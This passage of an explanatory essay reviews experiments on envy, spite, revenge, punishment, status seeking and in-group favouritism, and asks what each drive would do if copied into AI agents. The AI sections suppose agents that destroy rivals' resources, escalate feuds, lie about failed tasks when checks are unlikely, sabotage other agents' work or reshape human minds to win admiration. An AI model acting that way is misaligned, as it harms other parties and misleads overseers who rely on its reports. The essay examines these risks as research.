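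The estimates vary widely around the averages. Someone with an α of 0.467 would turn down offers below 2.4 out of 10 and pay up to 32p to destroy £1. But the median of the raw estimates is only 0.12, and someone with that α would not pay 1 to destroy 5. About 40% of the estimates are zero or negative, and a negative α means people value another's gain even when they are behind. In studies that measured both weights, people minded being behind more than being ahead only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

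People within the same study also differ. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) used a statistical method to sort people into groups that were not defined in advance. The method found the same three types in four separate data sets: people who dislike inequality, altruists and people who are mostly selfish. These types were very stable over time. Spiteful people were not common enough to form a group, which fits the low rates of destruction in one-sided games.

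### Benign and malicious envy

A person who is behind can also close the gap by catching up. Psychologists call the urge to improve oneself benign envy, and the urge to pull the other person down malicious envy. Some languages have separate words for the two, such as *benijden* and *afgunst* in Dutch. Niels van de Ven, Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters (2009) found that people describe the two kinds of envy as different experiences. Both are unpleasant, but only malicious envy comes with a wish for the other person to fail.

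In a later experiment, the same three psychologists asked students to imagine a fellow student who owned an iPhone. Students who felt benign envy were willing to pay more for an iPhone of their own. Those who felt malicious envy were willing to pay more for a BlackBerry, which would set them apart from the person they envied. Neither group had a chance to destroy anything, so the experiment doesn't measure how much envious people would pay to cause damage.

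Envy is more likely to be malicious when the other person's advantage seems undeserved. This may partly explain the emoji experiment, where burning more than tripled as the strangers did less of the work themselves, even though the pay gap stayed the same. It would also explain why Zizzo and Oswald's disadvantaged players burned gifts more heavily than winnings.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not distinguish between the two kinds of envy, because it measures envy only by the size of the gap. Suppose a player who is far behind has α = 0.5 and can spend 1 point either on practice that earns back 2 or on destroying 5 of a rival's points. Practice makes the player 1 point richer and the gap 1 point smaller, which is worth 1.5. Destruction makes the player 1 point poorer and the gap 4 points smaller, which is worth 1. The player therefore practises and looks benignly envious. If practice later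 earns back only 1.5 points, it is worth 0.75, and the same player switches to destruction. A person whose envy is benign would not destroy the rival's points, however little practice earned.

### Copying these drives into an agent that keeps comparing

People compare themselves mostly with those they know, and only some of the time. An AI agent could check the scores, budgets and user ratings of thousands of other agents every second, so an envious agent would almost always find one that was ahead of it.

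Suppose an agent has 100 points and its rival has 120, and the agent can repeatedly give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the rival's. An envious agent with α = 0.5 does this five times and stops when both have 95. A spiteful agent, with α above 0.25 and β below −0.25, continues after it takes the lead. It stops after 24 times, when the rival has nothing and it has 76. It could then target agents or people who had less than it did from the start.

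Envy can still ruin agents that are evenly matched. Suppose two envious agents start with equal scores, and in each round one of them gains 4 points by luck. The other gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of its rival's, which makes them equal again. Each now has 1 point less than at the start of the round, although luck had added 4 to their total. If they compare scores after every round, they keep losing points, even if neither is spiteful or has done anything wrong. If they compared scores only occasionally, luck would often even out the gap before either agent acted on it.

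Developers might want to keep benign envy, since an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to improve. But they might not be able to tell it from malicious envy during training. If an agent with α = 0.5 could always catch up through practice in training, it would never choose to harm a rival. It might do so for the first time after release, when it met a rival it couldn't catch up with that way.

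## Why do people take revenge, and does it sustain cooperation?

In an experiment by Staněk and colleagues, most of the students who burned a partner's money did so only if the partner had burned theirs. Revenge does far more damage outside the laboratory. McCullough and colleagues cite estimates that the desire for revenge contributes to 10–20% of homicides worldwide and 61% of school shootings. But they also think revenge protected our ancestors from exploitation when there were no police or courts to do so.

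### Revenge as deterrence

In their account, each of us gives other people's welfare some weight relative to our own. A man who gives his neighbour's welfare a weight of one half would make her lose up to 2 to gain 1 himself. If he does more harm than she expected, she learns that he gives her less weight than she thought, and revenge is a way to raise it. Revenge makes him careful when she might find out but doesn't make him care about her, so he may carry on as before when he can hide what he does.

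Suppose a man gains 2 by an act that costs a woman 1, and she then makes him lose 3. His loss deters him from harming her again only if he concludes that she would retaliate again. Onlookers can draw the same conclusion, so a reputation for revenge can also protect her from people who have never harmed her. Concern for such a reputation may explain why the presence of a third person doubles the chance that an argument between two men in the street turns violent, a finding that McCullough and colleagues cite.

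On this account, accidents should not provoke revenge, because they show nothing about how much the offender values the victim. A victim therefore has to tell accidents from deliberate harm to use revenge well.

Revenge can also deprive the avenger of whatever the offender would have done for them in future. McCullough and colleagues propose that forgiveness evolved to limit this loss. On this account, victims are more likely to hold back from revenge and show goodwill when the offender is unlikely to do more harm and when the relationship is valuable. People would therefore forgive a close friend who made a mistake more readily than a stranger who will probably steal again.

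Experiments provide good evidence that the threat of retaliation changes behaviour. In a 1977 experiment by Diamond, male students could give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had insulted their essays. They gave weaker shocks if they expected to swap places afterwards. Molm (1997) analysed five experiments in which pairs could reward or punish each other over 250 rounds. Partners rewarded each other more when they punished in response to being punished, and less when they punished regardless of what the other had done.

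People also take revenge when it can't deter anyone, for example on a driver they will never meet again. McCullough and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism that evolved among people who met repeatedly and now misfires among strangers. This explanation is plausible, but it means that such revenge can't count as evidence against their account. A better test is whether revenge has the features that a deterrent needs, such as sensitivity to witnesses. Victims retaliate more in front of an audience in some experiments but not in others.

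### What avengers want

Whatever revenge evolved to do, people who take it don't seem to think much about deterrence. *Revenge*, a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), concludes that among its immediate causes, "deterrence may be among the least influential". People mention deterrence when asked to justify their revenge, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it would prevent further harm. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge to protect themselves. Similarly, some players in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues paid for hidden punishment, which couldn't deter the person punished.

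Perhaps people take revenge because they expect it to make them feel better. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) tested whether revenge has this effect. Each of 48 students played a public goods game with three other players, whose moves a computer program chose. One of the three urged everyone to contribute and then contributed nothing. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51.

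After the last round, some students could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from any other player, and 14 out of 15 used this to punish the free rider. On a scale from 1 to 7, the mood of students in this group averaged 3.5, compared with 4.8 among students who had no chance to punish. Ten minutes later, they were also thinking more about the free rider. Yet all of them believed they would have felt worse if they had not been allowed to punish.

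A second experiment with 75 students gave similar results and added a group who watched another player do the punishing. The watchers' mood averaged 4.3, compared with 3.7 for students who could punish and 4.6 for those who saw no punishment. Carrying out the revenge, rather than watching it, seems to have lowered students' mood. Both experiments had only about 15 students in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

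McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, argues that the desire for revenge is a desire for deterrence, and that successful revenge can be exhilarating. The experiments by Carlsmith and colleagues don't rule this out, because the students in them punished anonymously after the game was over and never saw the free rider change her behaviour. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that people feel better about revenge when it brings about a positive change.

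If avengers want to be safe from further harm, courts or other institutions could satisfy them, as McCullough hopes. But if they mainly want the offender to suffer, a court that protects them without punishing the offender would leave them wanting revenge.

### Punishment in public goods games

Revenge could help a group even if it does little for the avenger's mood. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of four play the public goods game, giving each player 20 tokens per round. When players could pay to punish each other, contributions roughly tripled.

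In a 2002 experiment, Fehr and Gächter moved players to a new group after every round, so a free rider's later contributions went to other players and the punisher could not benefit from them. McCullough and colleagues report that players still paid to punish free riders, and that contributions still rose. The punishers may have been taking revenge or trying to enforce a norm.

In both experiments, the people who were punished could not hit back. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage in which players could pay to punish whoever had just punished them. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in the versions where groups changed every round.

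| Experiment | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter (2000) | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | about 12 |
| Nikiforakis, targets cannot hit back | 6.9 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Nikiforakis, targets can hit back | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The 5.0 is the average of three sessions with 12 players each. Nikiforakis reports 3.77 instead, which doesn't match his results for the separate sessions. Contributions rose in two of the sessions and fell in the third. By either figure, most of the benefit of punishment disappeared.

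Players who could retaliate did so after 25% of the 136 punishments. About 55% of these retaliations were as severe as the original punishment, and 13% were more severe. But the prospect of retaliation probably did more damage than the retaliation itself. The published paper, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concludes that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

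This result may depend on anonymity. Nikiforakis gave players new identification numbers every round, so they couldn't build a reputation. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) let players keep the same number throughout and found no sign that counter-punishment reduced cooperation. However, they compared their results with earlier experiments that had no counter-punishment, which is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment. They also found that letting players communicate raised contributions and earnings.

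### Punishing the generous

In public goods games, some players punish others who contributed at least as much as they did. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with comparable groups in 16 places around the world. Players in some places punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, which sometimes cancelled the benefit of punishment.

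By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing only about a third of their money, according to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*. Players in Boston, the most generous, took home more than 2.5 times as much as players in Muscat, the least generous.

Revenge probably explains part of this. The players who had received the most punishment were also the most likely to punish antisocially, perhaps because they blamed the high contributors for it. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of offences such as tax evasion. With only 16 groups of participants, we can't tell whether weak institutions cause antisocial punishment or merely occur in the same places. But the pattern suggests that punishment helps only where most people already agree on whom to punish.

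### Do punishers earn less?

In a public goods game, a player who wants to respond to a free rider can either punish them or stop contributing, but stopping also hurts the cooperators. Punishment is easier to compare with refusing to cooperate when there are only two players. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. In some sessions players could only cooperate or defect, while in others they could also punish, giving up 1 point to take 4 from their partner.

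| Benefit to the partner when a player pays 1 to cooperate | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 points | 43.0% | 59.7% |

Players cooperated more when punishment was possible, but they didn't earn significantly more on average, because punishment used up the gains. Those who punished most tended to earn least. In the version with the 2-point benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished.

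To check whether punishers earned less just because they happened to meet more defectors, Dreber and colleagues looked at what players did immediately after a partner defected. High earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish. In the version with the 2-point benefit, always punishing a defection, rather than never punishing it, was associated with earning about 0.8 points less per round. That is a large loss, since two players who always cooperated earned 1 point each per round.

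The payoffs help explain this. If a partner defected again, a player who also defected ended the round with 0 points, while one who punished ended with −2. Punishing would have been worth the lost points if it had made the partner cooperate later, but it typically didn't. Sometimes the partner punished back, and both lost heavily.

These interactions lasted only about three rounds on average. Punishment could pay off over a longer period, once players expect it and it becomes rare. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite an experiment by Gächter and colleagues (2008) in which punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds. But they also cite evolutionary models in which groups are less likely to gain, even in the long run, if players can retaliate.

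### Do people punish on behalf of others?

Free riders in a public goods game take advantage of everyone who contributes, so the people who punish them are usually victims themselves. Third-party punishment is punishment by someone the offender didn't harm. People do this in laboratory experiments, but Macé and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how common it is elsewhere.

Nicolas Baumard, one of the sceptics, reviewed the anthropological literature in 2010 and found that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats and instead avoid them and find other partners. If so, cooperation could have evolved largely because people who cheated lost their partners. Players in most punishment experiments can't switch partners, which may make punishment look more important than it is.

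Frank Marlowe and colleagues (2011) compared how people in societies of different sizes played economic games. People in small societies were about as ready as people in large ones to punish someone who had treated them unfairly, but less willing to punish someone who had treated a stranger unfairly. Marlowe and colleagues conclude that anger at one's own mistreatment is the more universal motive and is enough to explain how human cooperation began. They call punishment from this motive "spiteful", although it responds to unfair treatment and so is closer to revenge.

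Punishment can be important even when it is rare, because people seldom have to carry out a threat that works. Still, if Baumard and Marlowe are right, the desire to punish evolved mainly to protect the avenger and perhaps their family and friends. An AI agent that copied this desire would not necessarily enforce shared norms fairly.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

The high earners in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues played something like tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. This strategy retaliates mildly, answering one defection with one defection, and works well until somebody makes a mistake.

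Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and each has a 1% chance per round of doing the opposite of what they intended.

1. They cooperate until one of them, say Ana, defects by accident.
2. In the next round Ben copies her defection, while Ana copies his earlier cooperation. In the round after that, Ana defects and Ben cooperates. They go on taking turns to retaliate until there is another mistake, which takes about 50 rounds on average.
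3. That mistake is equally likely to help or to hurt. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by accident, peace returns. If the other player defects by accident, both are now defecting.
4. Once both are defecting, they continue until one of them cooperates by accident. That takes them back to taking turns.

To find out how often they cooperate in the long run, let p be the chance that a player cooperates in a given round and e the chance of a mistake. Ana cooperates in the next round if Ben cooperated and she makes no mistake, or if Ben defected and she does make one. The same is true of Ben, so

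p in the next round = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

In the long run p stops changing. Setting the two sides equal gives 2ep = e, so p = 1/2. The error rate cancels out, so even players who make a mistake once in a million rounds end up defecting half the time, though they take longer to get there. With a 1% error rate, cooperation falls to 75% after 34 rounds and 57% after 100.

In the long run, the players both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, take turns retaliating in half, and both defect in the remaining quarter. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, each earns an average of 47.5 points per round, instead of the 65 they would earn without mistakes.

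Some forgiveness solves most of the problem. Suppose each player forgives a defection with probability f and retaliates otherwise. If e is the chance of a mistake, a player cooperates after a defection with probability b = e + f(1 − 2e), and the long-run rate of cooperation is b/(b + e).

But too much forgiveness encourages exploitation. A player who deliberately defects once earns 90 points instead of 65, a gain of 25. If the partner retaliates in the next round, the player earns 10 instead of 65, a loss of 55. When the partner forgives with probability f, the defection changes the player's total by 25 − 55(1 − f) points on average.

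| Chance of forgiving a defection | Long-run cooperation, with 1% errors | Average gain from one deliberate defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −30 |
| 10% | 92% | −24.5 |
| 33% | 97% | −12 |
| 50% | 98% | −2.5 |
| 60% | 98% | +3 |

Players who forgive a third of defections earn about 64 points per round, and nobody gains by exploiting them. Forgiving even 10% brings them most of the way to that score. Similarly, in a few of the games Dreber and colleagues studied, a player kept cooperating after being cheated, and the partner then started to cooperate too.

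### What revenge would do in AI agents

The same arithmetic applies if players carry out their moves correctly but misread 1% of their partner's moves. Two neighbours who dealt with each other once a week would take about eight months to fall to 75% cooperation. Two AI agents that dealt with each other ten times a second would take 3.4 seconds. An agent that dealt with 1,000 others in every round would misread about ten moves per round, mistaking some cooperative moves for offences.

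Tit-for-tat at least keeps retaliation proportional to the loss that provoked it. If each agent instead responds to a loss by inflicting one that is 10% larger, perhaps because it counts its own losses more carefully than its opponent's, a loss of 1 point grows to more than 100 points after 50 replies.

Agents may also misjudge why another agent harmed them. People retaliate when punished because they assume the punisher had bad motives, according to *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment*. An agent that learned the same habit could mistake a software fault for hostility, or a fair punishment for an attack.

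Perfect records could help end a feud or prolong it. If Ana's log shows that she defected by accident, she can accept Ben's retaliation as fair and not retaliate in turn, and the feud ends after one round. But if Ben misread her move, her log shows that she cooperated and his shows that she defected, so each believes the other struck first. People in this position may eventually forget who started it, but an agent that never forgets and wants every wrong repaid has no reason to stop. Logs would therefore help most if both sides could check the same one.

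An agent that punished only to deter would have a reason to forgive, since it would lose more than it gained from a feud over a mistake, while a vengeful agent would have to give up something it wants in order to forgive. Macé and colleagues think developers should keep AI systems from punishing out of a wish to harm the offender, but still let them punish to deter. They warn that training might favour the vengeful motive anyway, because "harm whoever harmed you" may be simpler to learn than working out when punishment will do any good.

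If McCullough and colleagues are right, humans evolved to forgive as well as to take revenge, and whether they forgive depends on how much the relationship is worth to them. An AI agent might learn revenge without forgiveness, especially if it never met the same training partner twice and so lost nothing by making enemies.

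## What will people do for status?

Status brings practical benefits, such as influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources. This makes it hard to tell from everyday life whether people want status for its own sake.

*Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* concludes that people fundamentally want status, and not just because they want to belong. Across cultures, people's well-being, self-esteem and health seem to depend on how much others respect them. People also keep close track of their status. They tend to overrate themselves in other ways, but judge their own status in a group about as accurately as their peers do. Still, much of this evidence would look the same if people wanted status only for its benefits. A stricter test is to offer people a rank with no other benefits and see whether they pay for it.

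### Paying for applause

In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler describe a game they ran with 80 students. Each student in a group of four had 30 cards and chose how many to send in. The experimenter drew one of the group's submitted cards at random, and its owner won the first stage. The winner's chance of then getting $20 equaled the share of their cards they had kept. For example, a winner who had sent in 18 cards had a 40% chance.

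If all four players cared only about money, each would send in 13 cards, because that is the best reply when the other three do the same. The students sent in 16.09 on average. In a second version, where the experimenter announced who had won the first stage and encouraged the group to congratulate them, the average was 17.72. When a whole group sends in that many, each member's expected winnings fall from about $2.32 to $2.05, so the students gave up roughly an eighth of their expected winnings for a chance to be congratulated.

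The whole increase came from men, who sent in 19.7 cards instead of 16.7. Women sent in about 15.3 in both versions, and one woman who won said she felt embarrassed. The experimenter's request for applause may also have led students to think the first stage was the one that mattered.

### Sabotage when pay is equal

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) paid 585 French students a flat wage of €1 per round to decode numbers into letters, a task the researchers chose because it was boring. Students could read magazines instead for the same pay. They worked in groups of three, which changed after each of the ten rounds.

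Some students saw only their own score, while others also saw how they ranked in their group. In two other versions, students who saw their rank could pay 5 cents a point to add to their own score or anonymously cut someone else's. The ranking didn't affect anyone's pay, but later partners could see how often a student had come first or last. In some sessions, the computer also gave the top scorer a gold medal and the bottom scorer a donkey hat.

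| What students could pay for | Paid at least once, ranks only | Paid at least once, with medals and hats |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting another student's score | 35% | 51% |
| Adding to their own score | 35% | 41% |

Most of these students paid only occasionally. In sessions without medals and hats, about 7% paid for sabotage in a given round and 15% paid to raise their own score. Those who sabotaged someone spent 20% of that round's wage on average.

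The pattern of sabotage helps to separate status seeking from other motives. Students mainly targeted the person ranked just above them, whereas purely spiteful students would have had no reason to single out that person. Students also sabotaged more when their scores were tied, which envy doesn't explain, because an envious person has nothing to resent in an equal. But revenge played some part, since students who had just lost points to sabotage were more likely to sabotage others in the next round, even though their partners had changed.

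Sabotage did most of its damage by discouraging people from working. The table shows the average number of correct answers per round in the sessions without medals and hats.

| Version | Before students changed the scores | After |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.2 | – |
| Ranking | 28.8 | – |
| Ranking, with own score for sale | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Ranking, with sabotage | 25.5 | 25.1 |

Final scores were almost 4 points lower with sabotage than with ranking alone, but the sabotage itself removed only about 0.4 of a point. The rest of the gap came from students solving fewer problems. Students who never sabotaged anyone worked less even in rounds when nobody had sabotaged them.

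### Why everyone can't get ahead

Economists call something a positional good if its value to a person depends on how much of it others have. In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices, one where they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. People cared much less about their relative position when asked about holidays.

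A simple formula shows what this choice implies:

utility = own income ÷ (others' income)^γ

Someone with γ = 0 cares only about their own income, and someone with γ = 1 cares only about its ratio to other people's income. The two worlds are equally good if 50/25^γ = 100/200^γ, which gives γ = 1/3. So on this formula, about half of the respondents had a γ of at least 1/3. The choice was hypothetical, but Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, found mostly similar results in France.

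Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, asked 715 people whether they would accept less respect in order to have more than others. Some, for example, chose between a status of 5 out of 7 while others averaged 6, and a status of 4.5 while others averaged 4. Respondents generally preferred to be ahead, even if it meant less respect for everyone.

In a second study, Anderson and Hildreth told 226 students that their group had rated their status as either 4 or 6, and the other members' as either 4 or 6. Students felt better when the others had lower ratings. When everyone had the same rating, they felt no better with a 6 than with a 4. But Anderson and Hildreth had also told the students that the ratings would help decide who led the group in a later exercise, so some may have wanted a higher rating than the others in order to become leader.

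The members of a group can all gain respect at once, but they can't all rise in rank, because a group of three has one first place, one second and one third, however hard its members compete. Harvard Magazine gives Solnick's example of cosmetic surgery, which raises the standard of looks for everyone else. If everyone has it, they have all spent money to stay in the same relative position.

The waste can be large. Suppose n contestants compete for first place, which each of them values at V, and a contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. If one spends x and the others spend Y in total, the contestant's expected gain is

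V × x/(x + Y) − x

If one contestant spends x, the others spend Y in total and first place is worth V to the winner, the contestant's expected net gain is highest when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n contestants spend the same amount, Y = (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and the group spends V(n − 1)/n. Two contestants together spend 50% of V, four spend 75% and a thousand spend 99.9%. Each still has the same chance of winning as if nobody had spent anything. A developer that ran a thousand copies of a status-seeking agent could therefore lose almost everything the agents had to gain.

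This calculation assumes that the spending produces nothing else of value. If contestants compete by doing useful work, other people benefit. But competition for position can also harm people who would rather not take part. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that such competition often imposes large economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them, and proposes taxing it the way governments tax pollution.

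### Fear and admiration

People can rise in rank by making others fear them or by making others admire them. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White call these routes dominance and prestige. They argue in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that prestige evolved because people learn by copying. A novice hunter learns more by staying close to the best hunter, and defers to that hunter in return. Once people behave like this, newcomers can decide whom to copy by seeing who already receives the most deference.

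Dominance is the more obviously dangerous route to status because it depends on the ability to hurt people or take things from them. Someone who rules by fear also has a reason to keep others weak. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) cites a finding that nearly half of men and women gave status or reputation as the main reason for their last act of aggression. A prestigious person, by contrast, has to offer something others want, and people can stop deferring if they no longer think it worthwhile.

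Cheng and colleagues tested whether both routes work by putting 191 students into 36 groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon, and then the group spent 20 minutes agreeing on a joint ranking. Afterwards, the students rated how much they feared and how much they respected each other member of their group.

| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
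|---|---|---|
| Influence, as rated by the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the person's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much the group liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated, so students who inspired fear were about as respected as the others. Both were associated with influence, but much more weakly when Cheng and colleagues measured influence by the group's decision instead of by ratings. We can learn little about serious intimidation from the experiment, because the average dominance rating was only 2.3 out of 7.

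People may punish those who are dominant when they can do so safely. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Participants could anonymously give money to people they knew, take money from them or pay to reduce their money. People with more prestige received more gifts, and others were less likely to take from them or punish them. More dominant people also had more friends and received more gifts, but others feared and distrusted them, and more often took from them or punished them.

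This check works only if people can punish a dominant person. Redhead and colleagues note that punishment may be difficult, slow or impossible if that person has institutional power. The check would also fail against an AI agent that could identify anonymous punishers or was too powerful for people to hurt.

### When the wish for esteem does good

Prestige gives people a reason to become skilled and generous. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* describes an observational study of a university research group whose members worked to gain technical knowledge because it would earn them status. In experiments, people who gave more to their group gained respect, and people gave more when others could see their contributions. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, when students could see their rank but couldn't buy points or sabotage anyone, they solved about 25% more problems,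 and the share who did no work in a round fell from 7.8% to 0.6%.

Admired people can also spread good behaviour. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, use mathematical models to study how prestigious leaders can foster cooperation. The public goods game described earlier, in which each token put in returns 0.4 to each of four players, shows how this could work. A leader who contributes one token loses 0.6, but gets back 0.4 for every follower who copies the contribution. If two followers do so, they and the leader each gain 0.2 overall.

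However, people give status to those who seem valuable, whether or not they are. In an experiment described in the same review, researchers asked some participants to imagine a new job in which they could rise through the company. These participants then overrated themselves on skills that would win respect at work, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic ability. People also give more to charity when they think others are watching. According to the review, the desire for status may motivate people to look generous more than to be generous.

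### An agent that wants admiration

An AI agent that valued admiration would have a reason to do good work if people could judge the work well. Where they couldn't, it might do better by lying. Suppose it fails at a task. Admitting the failure earns it nothing, while claiming success earns 10 units of admiration if nobody checks and costs 40 if somebody does. On average it gains by lying if the chance of a check is below 20%. A more capable agent would find it easier to choose claims that nobody could check. (Language models already flatter people, though that doesn't show that they value admiration.)

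An agent that wanted people to think more highly of it than of other agents could succeed by doing better work, but also by hiding a rival's good work or introducing errors into it. If it only wanted people to think highly of it, it would have little reason to harm other agents.

People who seek status can deceive their admirers but can't alter their admirers' brains, as a powerful enough AI agent could. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses this danger through a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that a superhuman AI that wanted admiration would "brainwash humans into adoring fans" and then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

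The optimist replies that the wish for approval, which in the essay's account leads people to follow norms as well as seek status, can also develop into pride in one's own virtues. Some people, for example, care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. The pessimist doubts that such pride would last without real people who might catch the agent misbehaving, and points out that unchecked power often corrupts people. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee could not rewrite his citizens' brains, so his example is weak evidence about how an agent with that power would behave.

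## When do people favour their own group?

People compare groups as well as individuals, and they often treat members of their own group better than outsiders. They usually have practical reasons, such as friendship, shared interests or an old quarrel. To test whether membership alone leads to favouritism, an experimenter has to create groups without any of these.

### Groups with nothing in common

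In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Henri Tajfel, Michael Billig, R. P. Bundy and Claude Flament showed teenagers pairs of abstract paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and asked which they preferred. They then assigned each teenager at random to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, and privately told them which group they were in and that it was based on their answers. None of them knew who else was in either group. Each teenager then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could not keep any.

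For each decision, the teenagers chose one pair of rewards from a list, called a matrix. In one of the two matrices that Brown (2011) reproduces in *Prejudice*, the rewards always added up to 23, so the fairest choices were 12/11 and 11/12, with the own-group reward given first. More than 70% of the teenagers favoured their own group, but only moderately, and the average choice was between 14/9 and 13/10.

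The other matrix tested whether they would give up money to keep their group ahead. These are four of its 13 options, as a member of the Kandinsky group saw them:

| Reward to own group's member | Reward to other group's member | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Someone who cared only about their own group's earnings, or only about the total, would have chosen 19/25, which gave 19 points to the member of their own group and 25 to the other recipient. The average choice was between 13/13 and 12/11, which gave the member of the chooser's own group 6 or 7 fewer points and the other recipient 12 to 14 fewer.

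This result alone could reflect a wish for equality, since 13/13 is an equal split. The experimenters therefore presented each matrix again with the groups swapped. Someone who wanted equality would still choose 13/13, while someone who wanted their own group ahead would now choose 25/19. Tajfel and colleagues concluded that the teenagers mainly tried to maximise the difference between the groups. The teenagers also tried to maximise their own group's profit, but the groups' combined profit had no significant effect on their choices.

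Brown counts more than 20 replications in several countries. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though to varying degrees.

### How strong is it?

The meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), combined 212 experiments in which people could give something up to benefit others. On average, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). Assuming that generosity follows a bell curve, a person dealing with an insider would be more generous than another person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

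Nationality has a similar effect. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with 12 different partners. Players started each round with 10 units and chose how many to give to their partner, who received double. They gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality (d = 0.22). The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and did not depend on how well a country's institutions worked. Most players played for hypothetical money, but real payments made no difference in the three countries where the researchers tested them.

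An average tendency to favour one's own group can hide people who do the opposite. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) reanalysed these data in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* and found that 48% of players gave more to compatriots, 32% gave less and 20% gave the same. Each player made only four choices about compatriots, so some of this variation is probably chance. Still, in-group favouritism seems to be a widespread but weak tendency, rather than a strong one that everybody shares.

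### What a label changes

In the experiments by Tajfel and colleagues, favouritism cost the chooser nothing. Chen and Li tested whether it persists when people's own money is at stake in *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2008). They sorted students into groups by their taste in paintings, let each group discuss two more paintings online, and then had the students play short games in pairs. A control group played the same games without being sorted into groups.

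Chen and Li used a model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002), which has the same form as the two-player formula given earlier. From the students' choices, they estimated how much weight a player gives to the other's payoff when ahead (β) and when behind (α). These weights determine how much the other player has to gain or lose before a player finds it worth giving up 1 point.

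| Partner | β (when ahead) | α (when behind) | Gain to a poorer partner that is worth 1 point | Loss to a richer partner that is worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 0.474 | −0.008 | 1.1 | More than 100 |
| No groups | 0.427 | −0.049 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Other group | 0.323 | −0.112 | 2.1 | 10 |

Students who were ahead showed about 47% more concern for an insider than for an outsider. Those who were behind showed mild envy of outsiders and almost no envy of insiders. Even so, the average student would not have given up 1 point to destroy 5 points belonging to a richer outsider.

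The labels also made students about 19 percentage points more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for treating them well, and 13 points less likely to punish an insider for treating them badly. This partiality extends to disputes between other people. Chen and Li cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which third parties judged members of their own group more leniently when they broke a norm.

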